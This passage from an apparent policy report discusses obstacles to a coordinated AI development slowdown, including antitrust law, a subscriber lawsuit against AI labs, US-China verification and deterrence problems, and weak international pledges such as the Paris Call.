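| Altman and Brockman, November | Nothing that OpenAI would do alone | Capability ceilings that all frontier developers observe |

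Anthropic made every promise in the table that would cost a developer time.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. A company may slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so, but a court could find an agreement between them to slow down illegal even if they meant it to make AI safer. Geoff Penington of OpenAI named antitrust as one of the difficulties when he signed the July letter.

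On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public approval of a competitor's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, but even an unsuccessful suit could lead lawyers to advise executives against talking to their rivals. Companies that can't talk will find it hard to give each other the assurance that a coordination game requires.

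Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use an exemption to keep prices high or shut out newcomers in the name of safety. But while guidance shows companies what regulators are likely to tolerate, it doesn't stop private customers from suing, as they did in the September case.

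Irving's kind of pause largely avoids the problem because a company can begin it without an agreement. The company would still have to word its announcement carefully, since "we will resume unless you stop too" could look like an invitation to collude. A law requiring every developer to wait would be safer, because each company would be obeying the law instead of keeping a bargain with its competitors.

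### Agreement between states

Rules for American companies don't bind Chinese ones, so the size of the American lead over China limits how far the United States can slow down alone. President Trump has tied his support for regulation to that lead. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". US security agencies had already accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which makes trust harder to build.

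Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that has rolled back American work on AI governance and attacked other countries' attempts at coordination. The administration has kept some work on cybersecurity and alignment, where a catastrophe would threaten national security. A slowdown meant to prevent loss of control could fall within that work, so the administration's position doesn't rule out talks altogether.

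Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this is true only if both governments think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and each can be confident that the other is holding back. A government whose main concern is falling behind faces the payoffs in the first table, where restraint loses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that governments may worry more about falling behind because losing the race can seem certain and immediate, while a catastrophe seems uncertain and distant.

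Even two governments that feared the danger equally would have to check on each other, because no world authority can enforce an agreement between them and a state can secretly train a model or copy its weights. Fudenberg and Koh show how hidden progress undermines a pact. If the safe pace is half of full speed and a cheater goes undetected for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At moderate levels of risk, cooperation survives only if cheating is discovered quickly enough.

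Research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, indicates that an inspector with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work and check whether the results match. This would catch false declarations but wouldn't find undeclared data centres. Other researchers have suggested that states could deter cheating by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres, but this would be very dangerous if somebody misread the evidence.

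Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a more modest model. The two countries' leaders once announced a shared restraint on the role of AI that each side already considered wise for its own reasons, after negotiating only the timing and setting of the announcement. Parallel statements like this suit a coordination game, in which neither side gains by breaking its word. They would be of little use if either government still thought it could win by racing.

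So far, international agreements are weaker than what Anthropic has promised alone. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, but the British government's outline of the compact, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), doesn't list a limit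 on the pace of development among its subjects.
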